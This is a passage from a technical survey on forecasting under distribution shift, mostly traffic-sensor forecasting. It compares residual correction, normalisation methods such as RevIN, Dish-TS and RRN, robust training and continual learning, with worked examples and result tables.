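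### Errors that persist

Many residuals drift, so that a forecast that is too low now will probably be too low at the next step as well. Suppose the residual has mean zero, constant variance V and a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next:

R_t = 0.9 R_{t−1} + a new, unpredictable shock.

If the only available error is k steps old, the best correction is 0.9^k times that error, which removes a fraction 0.9^{2k} of the squared error. Copying the old error in full leaves an expected squared error of E[(R_t − R_{t−k})²] = 2V(1 − 0.9^k). The table compares the best correction with copying all or half of the old error.

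| Age of the error, in steps | Best multiplier | Squared error, best multiplier | Squared error, copied in full | Squared error, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −81% | −80% | −65% |
| 3 | 0.73 | −53% | −46% | −48% |
| 6 | 0.53 | −28% | −6% | −28% |
| 12 | 0.28 | −8% | +44% | −3% |
| 24 | 0.08 | −1% | +84% | +17% |

Copying in full is almost ideal after one step, but after 12 steps it raises the squared error by about 44%, while the best correction would still remove about 8%. By the scale rule, copying in full raises the squared error once the best multiplier, s*, is below 0.5, which here happens from the seventh step on. Twelve steps is a realistic age for an error, because when a model forecasts an hour ahead from five-minute readings, the newest known error of an hour-ahead forecast is for the present reading, 12 steps before the one to be predicted.

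Residuals of traffic models do stay correlated over time. On METR-LA, the *AZ-whiteness test* found more correlation over time than across space in the residuals of a gated graph network. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) notes that such tests don't measure how much a correction could improve the forecast. That improvement depends on how strong the correlation is at a lag equal to the age of the newest error available when the correction is made.

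This kind of correction cannot improve an efficient forecast. Patton and Timmermann (2005) prove in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* that if a forecast minimises expected squared error given the whole past of the series, its h-step errors are uncorrelated with those made h or more steps earlier. The newest h-step error available to a correction is exactly h steps old. If it is correlated with the error of the new forecast, the model therefore did not use some of the information in the past data, either because its window was too short, its fit was poor or the relation had changed.

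A correction that reduces error on average over a long test can still have become harmful partway through, because the persistence of errors can change. Liu and Vasnev simulated the average of two forecasts and added half of its last error to the next forecast. Halfway through, they lowered the step-to-step correlations of the two forecasts' errors from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. The correction reduced the squared error by 27% over the whole record but raised it by 11% after the break. Estimating the multiplier from all earlier errors, instead of fixing it at 0.5, raised the squared error after the break even more, by 21%, because the estimate still reflected the more persistent first half.

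Liu and Vasnev also tested corrections on quarterly forecasts by professional economists. For unemployment one quarter ahead, adding half of the preceding quarter's error reduced the RMSE by 14% when they left out the pandemic years. With the pandemic included, the same correction raised the RMSE by 16%, because it carried very large one-off errors into the next quarter. The economists could not have made this correction in real time, since the preceding quarter's figure is not yet published when they make their forecasts. With the latest error available to them, which was one quarter older, the best multiplier for the error reduced the RMSE by only about 1%.

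### Noise, change and misfit

The limit can be combined with the kinds of shift to show what each method has to work with. Let m₀(X) be the average outcome after input window X in the period of the archive, and m₁(X) the average outcome under current conditions. The residual then has three parts:

Y − f = (Y − m₁) + (m₁ − m₀) + (m₀ − f).

The first is noise, meaning whatever X cannot predict. The second, D = m₁ − m₀, is the change in the conditional mean, and the third, M = m₀ − f, is the backbone's misfit to the archive. Averaging the square over current conditions gives

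E[(Y − f)²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[D²] + E[M²] + 2E[DM].

The last term means that change and misfit can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose the model predicts 100 for some input window, where the archive average is 103, the current average is 108 and the noise variance is 100. The squared error is 100 + 8² = 164. A correction for the misfit to the archive adds 3 and reduces the squared error to 125, while one that tracks current conditions adds 8 and reduces it to 100.

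If the current average is 98 instead, the uncorrected forecast is off by 2 on average, and its squared error is 104. Adding the same 3 now raises the squared error to 125, even though the correction is exactly right for the archive. Conversely, robust training can make D + M smaller later by accepting some misfit to the archive.

Part of the noise may become predictable with more information. For any I that includes X,

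E[Var(Y|X)] = E[Var(Y|I)] + E[Var(E[Y|I] | X)],

where the second term is what the extra information can remove. If rainfall explains 20 of the 100 units of noise in the example, a forecaster that knows the rainfall can reach a squared error of 80. The rest is out of reach for any method with the same information.

| Method | Misfit | Change in the conditional mean | Noise given X |
|---|---|---|---|
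| Normalising inputs and restoring outputs | Yes, where it comes from unfamiliar levels or scales | Only if the relation stays the same after normalisation | No |
| Better or more robust training on the archive | Yes | Can limit the damage but not follow the change | No |
| Residual correction learned during training | Yes | No | Only with added inputs |
| Correction fitted once after training | Yes | Only change already present in the fitting data | Only with added inputs |
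| Model or correction updated during use | Yes | Yes, if the change lasts long enough to estimate | Partly, if past errors carry information from outside the window |
| Added data, such as weather or other places | Not by itself | Partly, if the data reveal the cause of the change | Partly |

"Yes" in the table means that a method can reduce that part of the error, although estimation noise may cancel the gain. Covariate shift has no column because it affects the error through misfit. Methods that reduce misfit can therefore help, provided they have been fitted to suitable examples.

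### Absolute error

Under absolute error, the best correction is the median of R given I rather than the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general result from which this follows. The median and mean are equal if the distribution of R given I is symmetric, but traffic residuals are often asymmetric because an accident can slow a road far more than favorable conditions can speed it up.

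Whether a correction helps can depend on the error metric. In the earlier example of an input window followed by 100 vehicles on 90 days and 200 on ten, a forecast of 100 is the median and has a mean squared error of 1,000. Adding 10 gives the mean, which reduces the mean squared error to 900 but raises the MAE from 10 to 18. So if researchers train a backbone on absolute error and evaluate a correction on squared error, the correction can reduce the error using X alone, even if the backbone was optimal for its own objective and the distribution hasn't shifted.

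For normally distributed residuals with mean zero, the MAE is proportional to the standard deviation, so a correction that multiplies the mean squared error by some factor multiplies the MAE by the square root of that factor. For the persistent errors, the best correction from a one-step-old error reduces the MAE by 56%, and the best correction from a 12-step-old error reduces it by 4%. Copying the 12-step-old error in full raises the MAE by 20%. The points at which a correction starts to do harm are the same for both measures.

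## Normalising inputs and restoring outputs

A forecaster trained on traffic counts around 100 can do badly once counts have grown to 150, even if they rise and fall in the same pattern. Normalisation removes each input window's level and scale before the forecast and restores them afterwards. It needs no new labels after deployment, but it assumes that the horizon's level can be inferred from the input window.

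### Reversible instance normalisation

The best-known version is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. It treats each node separately and has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the node's readings in the input window.
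2. Replace each reading x with α(x − μ)/σ + β, where α and β are trainable numbers.
3. Pass the result to the backbone, which returns a forecast z in these units.
4. Undo step 2, so that the final forecast is σ(z − β)/α + μ.

Berthelier and colleagues tested RevIN with and without α and β and found almost no difference. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) found the same with other backbones in *APT*, so the examples here omit α and β.

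Suppose a window contains the values 90, 100, 110. Its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 10, so the backbone receives −1, 0, 1. If it returns 2, the forecast is 100 + 2 × 10 = 120. If traffic then grows by 50%, the window becomes 135, 150, 165, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. The backbone again receives −1, 0, 1 and returns 2, but the forecast is now 150 + 2 × 15 = 180, which is also 50% higher.

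If other inputs such as the time of day stay the same, multiplying every reading in a window by a positive number a and adding b changes the forecast from ŷ to aŷ + b. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the normalised window does not change, and neither does z.

This helps most when nodes differ greatly in size. Berthelier and colleagues tested the transformer PatchTST on electricity customers and dates that were not in the training data, using a week of hourly readings to predict the next day. Its mean squared error was 23.55 when they standardised all the data with one overall mean and standard deviation, and 0.93 with RevIN. The error fell further, to 0.59, when they computed the training loss before step 4 instead of after it. They suggest that this change gives small and large customers equal weight in training.

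### When the horizon has a different level

On the road that averages 40 vehicles in the hour before the morning peak and 120 in the hour after, an input window with a standard deviation of 5 requires the backbone to return z = (120 − 40)/5 = 16. If the next morning has the same averages but a standard deviation of 8, the same output gives a forecast of 40 + 16 × 8 = 168, which is 48 too high. The correct output would be 10, but the backbone can't detect the change in standard deviation because every normalised window has a standard deviation of 1.

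RevIN would handle this well if the gap between the two levels were always the same multiple of σ. Berthelier and colleagues found that in real data the multiple varied considerably over time, even for a single user.

A single bad reading can also distort μ and σ. If eleven of twelve readings are 100 and a faulty one is 700, the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 173, so an output of 0 gives a forecast of 150. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) blame such outliers for RevIN raising DLinear's mean squared error on the Electricity dataset from 13.28 to 104.02. A median-based version had an error of 12.92. Berthelier and colleagues found that RevIN helped on Electricity, but they had removed constant windows and customers with many missing values, which may explain much of the disagreement.

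Dish-TS, the method from Fan and colleagues, estimates the horizon's level and scale separately. One small network computes a level φ_b and a scale ξ_b for the input window, and another computes φ_h and ξ_h for the horizon. Both networks receive only the input window. The forecast is

ŷ = ξ_h · f((x − φ_b)/ξ_b) + φ_h,

where f is the backbone. In the version they tested, each level is a weighted sum of the window's readings, passed through a simple nonlinear function, with trainable weights for each series. Each scale is the root mean square distance between the window's readings and the corresponding level. The training loss includes a penalty for the squared gap between φ_h and the true mean of the horizon.

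On the morning road, Dish-TS can learn a φ_h of 120, so the backbone no longer has to produce the jump. But ξ_h measures how far the *input* readings are from the horizon's level, so it is √(80² + 5²), or about 80. An error of 0.1 in the backbone's output becomes an error of 8 vehicles, compared with 0.5 under RevIN. Like any method that uses only the window, Dish-TS also cannot distinguish identical windows that have different futures.

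Fan and colleagues report that Dish-TS improved forecasts by an average of 28.6% for single series and 21.9% for several series at once. These improvements are relative to backbones given unscaled data, two of which hardly converged on Electricity. With the transformer Autoformer as the backbone, Dish-TS also had an 8% to 36% lower squared error than RevIN on electricity and weather data. None of their datasets came from traffic sensors. Li, Shao and colleagues later tested both methods with four backbones on six datasets, and Dish-TS had a lower squared error than RevIN in only two of the 24 combinations.

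### Reversible Residual Normalization

RevIN and Dish-TS normalise each node without using its neighbours. *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift* proposes RRN, which also uses the graph. "Residual" here refers to a network block that adds a learned change G(x) to its input, H(x) = x + G(x), not to the forecast error Y − Ŷ.

RRN first standardises the input window with the window's own statistics, to keep extreme values under control. It then passes the data through two blocks of the form

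H(X) = X + ReLU(Â · BSN(X) · W).

Here BSN is bounded scale normalisation, Â is a normalised adjacency matrix that mixes each node's values with its neighbours', W is a matrix of trainable weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The backbone forecasts from the transformed data. RRN then runs the blocks backwards on the forecast and restores the original scale.

Ordinary normalisation divides by σ, which causes trouble when a window is almost constant and σ is near zero. BSN subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by

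αδ / (softplus(σ − δ) + δ), where softplus(u) = ln(1 + e^u).

Softplus is always positive, so the multiplier stays below α however small σ becomes. With α and δ both at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.08 for a window with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.65 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01, which ordinary normalisation would multiply by 100.

The upper limit makes it possible to run the blocks backwards. Given a block's output z, RRN must find the x for which x + G(x) = z. Exactly one such x exists if G always brings points closer together, that is, if for some L below 1

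‖G(x₁) − G(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂.

This is the Lipschitz condition, and the smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of G. This constant is at most the product of the limits for the parts of the block. The limits are 0.9 for BSN, 0.9 for the weights, and 1 each for the adjacency matrix and ReLU, so the constant is at most 0.81.

RRN finds x by fixed-point iteration, starting from x₀ = z and repeating x_{k+1} = z − G(x_k). If G(x) = 0.5x and z = 12, the successive values are 12, 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and they converge to the solution, 8. If G(x) = 1.5x, the values are 12, −6, 21 and −19.5, and they move further from the solution, 4.8, with each iteration. When L is 0.81, 20 iterations reduce the error to at most 1.5% of its initial value.

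The safety margin was smaller in practice than this calculation suggests. In a test on wind power, raising the weight limit from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the three-step MAE from 61 to 220, and further iterations no longer made the inversion more accurate. The blocks should have remained invertible, because the calculated bound was still only 0.9. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that BSN also has trainable multipliers, which the calculation assumes to be 1.

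The paper evaluates RRN with five backbones on four datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain traffic speeds from 207 and 325 sensors, and SDWPF contains the power output of 134 wind turbines. LargeST-SD's training data comes from 2019 and its test data from three months of 2021. The table gives the MAE 12 steps ahead without and with RRN, averaged over five runs.

| Backbone | LargeST-SD | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | SDWPF |
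|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 43.35 → 36.69 | 3.69 → 3.64 | 1.98 → 1.95 | 117.24 → 116.08 |
| DCRNN | 48.70 → 46.26 | 4.09 → 4.04 | 2.29 → 2.26 | 126.81 → 124.96 |
| Auto-DSTSGN | 38.89 → 36.65 | 3.66 → 3.57 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 113.71 → 113.32 |
| GMAN | out of memory | 3.63 → 3.61 | 2.03 → 1.97 | 116.55 → 115.78 |
| STPGNN | 41.11 → 40.62 | 4.06 → 3.96 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 116.57 → 116.39 |

RRN reduced the error in every case, but usually by less than 3%. The largest reduction, 15%, was for Graph WaveNet on LargeST-SD, the dataset with the longest gap between training and testing. (The paper's text also claims reductions of 7.7% and 5.4% for Graph WaveNet on wind power at three and six steps, but its table of results gives 2.1% and 2.7%.)

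The graph convolution accounts for only part of the improvement. RRN without graph convolution kept between half and three quarters of the gain when applied to DCRNN on wind power, depending on the horizon.

### Adding the time and stored patterns

A window that reads 40 throughout could come before the morning peak or after the evening one. The APT module from Li, Shao and colleagues uses the clock to tell such cases apart. It represents the time of day and day of the week at the start of the input window and at the end of the horizon as lists of trainable numbers. It compares these with a small set of learned prototypes, blends the closest matches, and computes a scale γ and an offset β from the result. The forecast becomes

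ŷ = (σ/γ) · (f(γx̃ + β) − β) + μ,

where x̃ is the normalised window. The prototypes let rare combinations of hour and weekday borrow from similar ones.

APT uses γ and β to change the backbone's input, so that a morning window and an evening window with the same shape no longer look identical. It removes the same γ and β afterwards, so it does not simply add a typical morning rise to the forecast. If the backbone just repeated the last reading, γ and β would cancel and APT would change nothing.

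With RevIN and an iTransformer backbone, APT reduced the standardised MSE on ETTh1 by 9%, from 0.485 to 0.441. On Traffic, a set of hourly road-sensor readings, the error rose from 0.412 to 0.415. These windows covered 336 hours, so the backbone could already detect the daily and weekly cycles in the data. Timestamps should help more when the window is only one or three hours, unless the backbone already receives the time, as STID does.

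*Memory-facilitated Joint-space Shift Adaptation in Traffic Forecasting* (Wei, Haitao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses stored patterns. Its method, ST-Align, has one memory module to align the input data and another to align the backbone's internal representations. *DRAN* (2025) focuses on the spatial relationships between nodes, and includes a module to preserve them when each series is normalised over time. All three methods can restore information about recurring conditions, but a time stamp or a stored pattern cannot reveal a change that began after training.

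### Losses on traffic sensors

Ma and colleagues added RevIN and Dish-TS to two backbones on LargeST-SD to compare them with their own method, ReLearner. Both methods made the forecasts worse. These tests used only 2019 data and forecast the next three hours from the previous three hours of readings. *Reversible Residual Normalization* includes a similar comparison with DCRNN. The table gives the MAE from both papers.

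| Data | Backbone | Steps ahead | No added normalisation | RevIN | Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LargeST-SD, 2019 | STID | average of 1–12 | 18.00 | 25.72 | 27.75 |
| LargeST-SD, 2019 | STGCN | average of 1–12 | 19.53 | 21.56 | 27.59 |
| LargeST-SD, 2019 to 2021 | DCRNN | 3 | 20.55 | 20.88 | 21.54 |
| LargeST-SD, 2019 to 2021 | DCRNN | 12 | 48.70 | 58.07 | 53.36 |
| METR-LA | DCRNN | 12 | 4.09 | 4.54 | 4.33 |
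| PEMS-BAY | DCRNN | 12 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| SDWPF | DCRNN | 12 | 126.81 | 127.88 | 125.19 |

(The DCRNN error on PEMS-BAY without normalisation differs slightly between two tables in the paper.)

Both groups were promoting a competing method and had little reason to tune RevIN or Dish-TS carefully. But they are separate groups that used different backbones, and both found lower accuracy on traffic sensors. The results from Berthelier and colleagues are more independent because their paper studies RevIN itself. On Traffic, RevIN raised PatchTST's squared error by 12% to 19% compared with ordinary standardisation, and DLinear's by a similar amount. Results from Li, Shao and colleagues on the same dataset are mixed. RevIN reduced iTransformer's squared error from 0.986 to 0.412, hardly changed SparseTSF's (0.443 and 0.445), and raised Informer's from 0.830 to 0.874.

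Ma and colleagues argue that these methods neglect differences between places. A more specific explanation is that normalisation removes information carried by a sensor's level. Suppose a road can carry at most 200 vehicles per time step. A window of 80, 90, 100 is followed by 110, while a window of 180, 190, 200 is followed by 200, because the road is full. Both windows normalise to −1, 0, 1, but the correct normalised outputs are 2 and 1. Under squared error, the best single output for both windows is 1.5, which gives forecasts of 105 and 205, and the second exceeds the road's capacity. Berthelier and colleagues use a similar example of saturation.

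The DCRNN results fit this explanation. On LargeST-SD, RevIN raised the error by less than 2% three steps ahead and by 19% twelve steps ahead. The recent average is a good starting point for forecasting 45 minutes ahead, but traffic three hours ahead depends more on the time of day and on the road's usual level and capacity.

Losing the sensor's identity cannot be the whole explanation, because STID's embeddings still identified the sensor and the time. RevIN nevertheless raised STID's MAE by 43%, compared with 10% for STGCN, which has no such embeddings. A possible reason is that RevIN multiplies everything STID has learned about a sensor and an hour by the current window's σ. A morning rise of 80 vehicles would then be predicted as too large after an hour of uneven traffic and too small after a smooth one. STID's RMSE also more than doubled, from 30.75 to 64.92, so some errors became very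 large. A direct test would keep the normalisation and give the backbone μ and σ as extra inputs. If the accuracy losses disappeared, the cause would be missing information about level and scale.

Berthelier and colleagues offer another explanation for Traffic. They found that RevIN increased the distance between the training and test inputs from 0.32 for the raw data to 0.92. This comparison depends on the units, because multiplying all readings by the same number changes the distance. Ordinary standardisation, which only changes the units and the zero point, raised it to 1.39. RevIN therefore brought the training and test inputs closer together than standardisation did, but its forecasts were worse, which can happen when normalisation also removes information that distinguishes inputs with different futures.

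This also suggests that RevIN is more useful when levels vary widely. Electricity customers differ enormously in size, so unfamiliar levels are a serious problem and RevIN's benefit can outweigh the information it removes. On Traffic, levels differ much less between sensors and periods, so there is less to gain. Window length also matters, because the mean of a full week describes a sensor's general level, while the mean of three hours mostly reflects the time of day.

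### Why a change in the relation remains

Normalisation can remove one kind of conditional shift, in which inputs and labels change level or scale together. If every reading in the inputs and labels becomes a times its former value plus b from some date on, RevIN gives the backbone the same normalised inputs as before, and the normalised labels are also unchanged. Forecasts are then as accurate as they were, apart from the change of units. One example is the recalibrated sensor that reads 10% high, where P(Y|X) changes in the raw data but the relation between normalised inputs and labels stays the same.

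Normalising inputs and restoring outputs can't remove a change in what follows the same input window. After training, the normalisation, backbone and restoring step together form a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same forecast. When the city reverses its one-way system, the two sensors still read 100 and 100, so any forecast that was right before is now wrong. The same is true of Dish-TS, RRN and APT, because their trained parts are also fixed.

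RevIN can adjust for a lasting change only if the change appears in the input window. If traffic rises permanently by 20 vehicles at noon, forecasts issued before noon will be too low for the afternoon. Once the input window contains only data from after noon, its mean is 20 higher and RevIN raises the forecast by 20. But if traffic in the hour before the morning peak stays at 40 vehicles while traffic in the following hour grows from 120 to 140, an input window covering only the first hour doesn't show the change. The forecast will then be 20 vehicles too low every morning until the model or a correction learns from the new labels.

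## Training for robustness and updating the whole model

Normalisation does not change the learned relation between input and output. Robust training is meant to make the backbone rely from the start on relations that will still hold after deployment. Continual learning keeps training the model on new labels as they become available.

### Relations that hold across environments

Robust training divides the archive into environments, such as different periods, places or conditions, and looks for relations that hold in all of them. CauSTG, from *Maintaining the Status Quo* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023), was an early version for spatiotemporal data. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of city data, describe it as searching for trained weights that remain stable.

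A model risks relying on an input that merely happened to track the label. *diffIRM* (2025) gives a toy example in which the true relation is y = x₁ and x₂ is such an input. Its method learns y = 0.93x₁ + 0.10x₂, which is close to the truth, but the x₂ term still adds 2 to the forecast when x₂ is 20 and 6 when x₂ is 60. *ComS2T* (2024) shows that, for linear models in general, the error caused by a misleading input grows by the same factor as the input's average.

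Ordinary training minimises the average error over the archive, while robust training minimises the error in the worst environment. Suppose the same input window precedes 100 vehicles in one environment, which makes up 90% of the archive, and 140 in another. Under squared error, the ordinary model predicts the average, 104, and the robust model predicts 120. If the rarer environment becomes permanent, the robust forecast is off by 20 and the ordinary one by 36. But if traffic instead falls to 60, which never occurred in the archive, the robust forecast is off by 60 and the ordinary one by 44. The benefit of robust training therefore depends on whether the archive, or the artificial environments made from it, covers the kinds of change to come. *Learning with Calibration* argues that such coverage is rare in practice.

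### STONE and STOP

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Kill both Spatial and Temporal shifts with one STONE*, create environments by cutting links in the graph. Their method, STONE, first builds graphs from the current similarity between nodes. In their traffic example, similarity comes from dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two series while allowing one to run ahead of the other. STONE then looks for K masks, each of which removes some links, that make the model's losses L₁, …, L_K differ as much as possible. Training minimises

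Var(L₁, …, L_K) + β · mean(L₁, …, L_K).

The variance term rewards a model for having the same loss whichever links are missing, even if that loss is high. Suppose one model has losses of 10 and 30 under two masks. The variance is 100 and the mean is 20, so the total at β = 1 is 120. A model with a loss of 100 under both masks has a total of only 100. Here β, which multiplies the mean, has to exceed 1.25 before the much more accurate model has the lower total. Since variance is in squared units, the right β also depends on the scale of the losses.

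New nodes have no trained embedding, so STONE represents each node's position with a Fréchet embedding, which lists the node's distance to the nearest member of each of several subsets of the known nodes. With two subsets, a sensor 3 km from the first and 7 km from the second gets the coordinates (3, 7). A new sensor gets its coordinates the same way, without training, and the number of coordinates does not change. The embedding contains information about a sensor's location but not about how its traffic behaves.

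STOP, which largely the same group proposed in *Robust Spatio-Temporal Centralized Interaction for OOD Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), removes direct messages between nodes. Instead, a small number of shared context units collect information from all nodes, and each node then reads from the units. With the 716 San Diego sensors and eight units, this takes about 11,500 attention weights, compared with about 513,000 for every pair of sensors. A new node can use the units at once because it needs no trained path to particular neighbours. However, eight summaries are too coarse to preserve every local queue.

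STOP creates training environments by disturbing the messages that its context units collect. Training minimises the loss under the worst disturbance that affects a fixed number of nodes, so the model cannot depend too heavily on any few of them. Some advanced graph networks became more accurate on shifted data when the researchers removed node-to-node messages. But removing STOP's context units made its forecasts worse, so some exchange between nodes remained useful.

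Both methods were more accurate than their competitors. STONE's largest improvement was nearly 20% across the shifted San Diego split described earlier and a similar split for the San Francisco Bay Area. In these tests, the network lost 5% of its nodes and gained 5% to 15% new ones. STOP's evaluation covers six datasets and 14 competing models. For changes over time, it trains on the first 60% of one year and tests on the last 20% of each later year. For changes to the network, it removes 10% of the nodes and adds 30% new ones. STOP's largest improvements were 17.0% for generalisation and 18.4% for new nodes.

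STOP did less well in a later outside comparison. *VaryST* trains models on 2011 data and tests them on 2012 to 2017 without updates. Its own model had an MAE 16% to 22% lower than STOP's. VaryST identifies nodes by their long-term history and searches for other nodes that currently behave similarly, so the additional history may explain part of the difference.

The masks also limit robust training, because cutting links prepares a model for a relation that disappears but not for one that reverses. When the city reverses its one-way system, traffic falls on the first road and rises on the second, and no version of the old graph with missing links reproduces that change.

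### Continual learning on a growing network

Chen and Liang (2024), in *Expand and Compress*, study networks that gain sensors over several years. Fine-tuning the whole model on each new period can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. Their method, EAC, avoids this by freezing most of the model:

1. In the first period, train the backbone together with a short vector for each node, which EAC adds to that node's input features.
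2. Freeze the backbone.
3. In each later period, create vectors for the new nodes and train only the pool of vectors.

EAC keeps the pool small by storing it as the product of two thin matrices, one with six numbers per node and one shared by all nodes. If each vector had 64 entries, this would reduce the storage for 871 nodes from 55,744 numbers to 5,610.

The main test uses three data streams. The traffic stream runs from 2011 to 2017 and grows from 655 to 871 sensors over seven periods. The air-quality stream grows from 1,087 to 1,202 stations over four periods, and the wind-power stream grows from 103 to 134 turbines, also over four periods. Within each period, the first 60% of the data is used for training and the last 20% for testing. The table gives the RMSE 12 steps ahead, averaged over periods.

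| Training scheme | Traffic | Air quality | Wind power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period only, never updated | 27.73 | 41.96 | 11.02 |
| Retrained from scratch each period | 26.95 | 39.61 | 5.80 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on all nodes | 26.64 | 39.33 | 5.76 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on new nodes only | 36.77 | 39.62 | 5.76 |
| EAC | 24.17 | 38.22 | 5.46 |

Plain retraining nearly halved the error on wind power but reduced it by only 3% on traffic. EAC had a lower error than retraining on all three streams, by 10% on traffic, 4% on air quality and 6% on wind power. On traffic, fine-tuning only on new nodes was much worse than never updating, which is consistent with catastrophic forgetting.

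EAC's advantage over retraining may come largely from its node vectors. They work like the node embeddings of earlier models, and the retrained backbone had none. Consistent with this, when Chen and Liang added small trainable updates to the temporal layers, which all nodes share, the RMSE on traffic was 26.81, almost the same as with retraining. A fairer test would retrain a backbone with node embeddings in every period. The retrained model also used only the current period's data, so the results don't show that EAC would beat retraining on all the data collected so far. Chen and Liang consider such retraining often impractical because of the storage and computing it requires.

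EAC needs enough labels from each new period. It has no trained vector for a newly installed sensor, whereas STONE and STOP can forecast for one immediately. When Chen and Liang used only 20% of each period's data, every scheme lost accuracy, but EAC remained the best. In *Learning with Calibration*, Chen and Liang later criticised continual fine-tuning for depending on training data from each period.

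### Adapting to drift before the labels arrive

Even a model that updates at every step can learn only from forecasts made at least H steps ago, and the relation may have changed since. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, try to predict that change. At each time t, their method, Proceed, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with one gradient step on the newest matured sample, (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}).
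2. Use one small network to summarise that sample as a list of numbers, c_{t−H}, and another to summarise the current input window as c_t. The estimated drift is δ = c_t − c_{t−H}.
3. Turn δ into multipliers α and β for each layer, and replace each weight w_ij with α_i β_j w_ij.
4. Make the forecast with the rescaled weights, then discard the multipliers.

For example, row and column multipliers of 1.2 and 0.9 change a weight of 0.5 to 0.54. Rescaling whole rows and columns keeps the number of added parameters small. A direct map from 100 drift features to a million weights would need 100 million parameters.

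Zhao and Shen shuffle the archive samples to create many artificial drifts, train the networks that produce the multipliers on them, and freeze those networks during use. They assume that drifts recur even when the conditions are new, and that similar drifts need similar changes to the weights. A plot of the summaries from one electricity-transformer dataset gives some support. Many later conditions lay far from anything in the training data, but far fewer of the drifts did. Replacing the drift with c_t alone raised the mean squared error by 6.5% with PatchTST but by only 1.2% with iTransformer.

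The main test uses five datasets, with the first 20% of each for training, the next 5% for validation and the remaining 75% for testing. All backbones include RevIN, so any gain is beyond what normalisation provides. The table compares the mean squared errors of a frozen model, plain gradient updates (step 1 alone) and Proceed, averaged over horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps.

| Dataset | PatchTST, frozen | PatchTST, gradient updates | PatchTST, Proceed | iTransformer, frozen | iTransformer, gradient updates | iTransformer, Proceed |
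|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 4.387 | 3.765 | 3.468 | 5.237 | 4.506 | 4.216 |
| ETTm1 | 0.681 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.747 | 0.590 | 0.543 |
| Weather | 1.021 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 1.205 | 1.140 | 1.017 |
| Electricity | 5.064 | 4.899 | 4.732 | 5.003 | 4.965 | 4.752 |
| Traffic | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.356 | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.352 |

With PatchTST, gradient updates alone provided about two thirds of the total gain on ETTh2 and half on Electricity, but only about an eighth on Traffic. The weekly cycle may explain the Traffic result. Traffic readings are hourly and all three horizons are whole days, so the newest matured sample comes from the same hour one, two or four days earlier. The difference between a Friday and a Saturday recurs every week and is easy to learn. Giving the frozen model the day of the week as an input would show how much of the gain remains.

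Zhao and Shen report average error reductions of 10.3% for PatchTST, 12.9% for iTransformer and 42.3% for TCN, a convolutional network, all relative to frozen models. The TCN reduction is so large largely because the frozen TCN performed poorly. On Electricity at 24 steps, Proceed reduced TCN's error from 57.8 to 5.9, while PatchTST had an error of 4.2 without any updates. Because the training set is short, the models can also learn a lot from later data. None of the competing methods retrains from scratch on all the accumulated data.

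Proceed cannot adjust in advance for a change that does not show up in the inputs. Just after the one-way system reverses, both sensors still read 100, so c_t is the same as it would be without the reversal. Only step 1 can respond, once the first labels from after the change have matured. Proceed also averages its summaries over all series, so a change at one sensor out of 800 hardly affects δ. Its assumption is most plausible for changes that many places share.

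### When the links between nodes change

A small output correction is usually enough for a large change in level, because most of the change can be estimated from a few errors observed after it. Updating a backbone with tens of thousands of weights requires estimating far more parameters.

A change in the links between nodes is harder to correct from outside the model. For instance, subway construction that closes a road can weaken the link between two sensors and strengthen another. Suppose the next traffic reading at sensor C is normally 0.8 times the current reading at sensor A, plus noise with a variance of 20, where readings are deviations from each sensor's average. After the closure, C depends on sensor B instead, in the same way. A and B vary independently, each with a variance of 100. The table gives the expected squared error at C.

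| Model | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model that uses A | 20 | 148 |
| Robust model that ignores A | 84 | 84 |
| Frozen model, with the best correction computed from its forecast for C | 20 | 84 |
| Model retrained on enough current data | 20 | 20 |

The forecast for C contains no information about B, so the best the correction can do is cancel the outdated forecast and return C's average. Retraining removes a further 64. A correction that also took B's readings as an input could match retraining, but it would have to learn the new link itself. If nobody knows which link has changed, there are about 513,000 possibilities in a network of 716 sensors. A correction based on recent errors could also help if the difference between A and B lasts longer than the label delay.

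In this example, the robust model does 64 worse than the frozen one before the closure and 64 better afterwards, so it is better overall only if the closure is in force more than half the time. On PEMS04, the LSTM was similarly less accurate than Graph WaveNet in the training year but more accurate a year later.

Output corrections can still reduce error after the backbone is updated. Adding ST-TTC, a small correction that learns during deployment, to STONE and EAC reduced their errors further, by about a third for EAC on wind power but by less than 3% on traffic and air quality. Retraining also has to be frequent enough to catch temporary changes. If the road closes for only two months, a model that updates once a year may miss the closure entirely or learn it just before the road reopens.

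## Learning the input-label residual during training

Updating a whole backbone takes new labels and changes many parameters. Building a correction into the backbone and training the two together on the archive avoids such updates, because both stay fixed after deployment.

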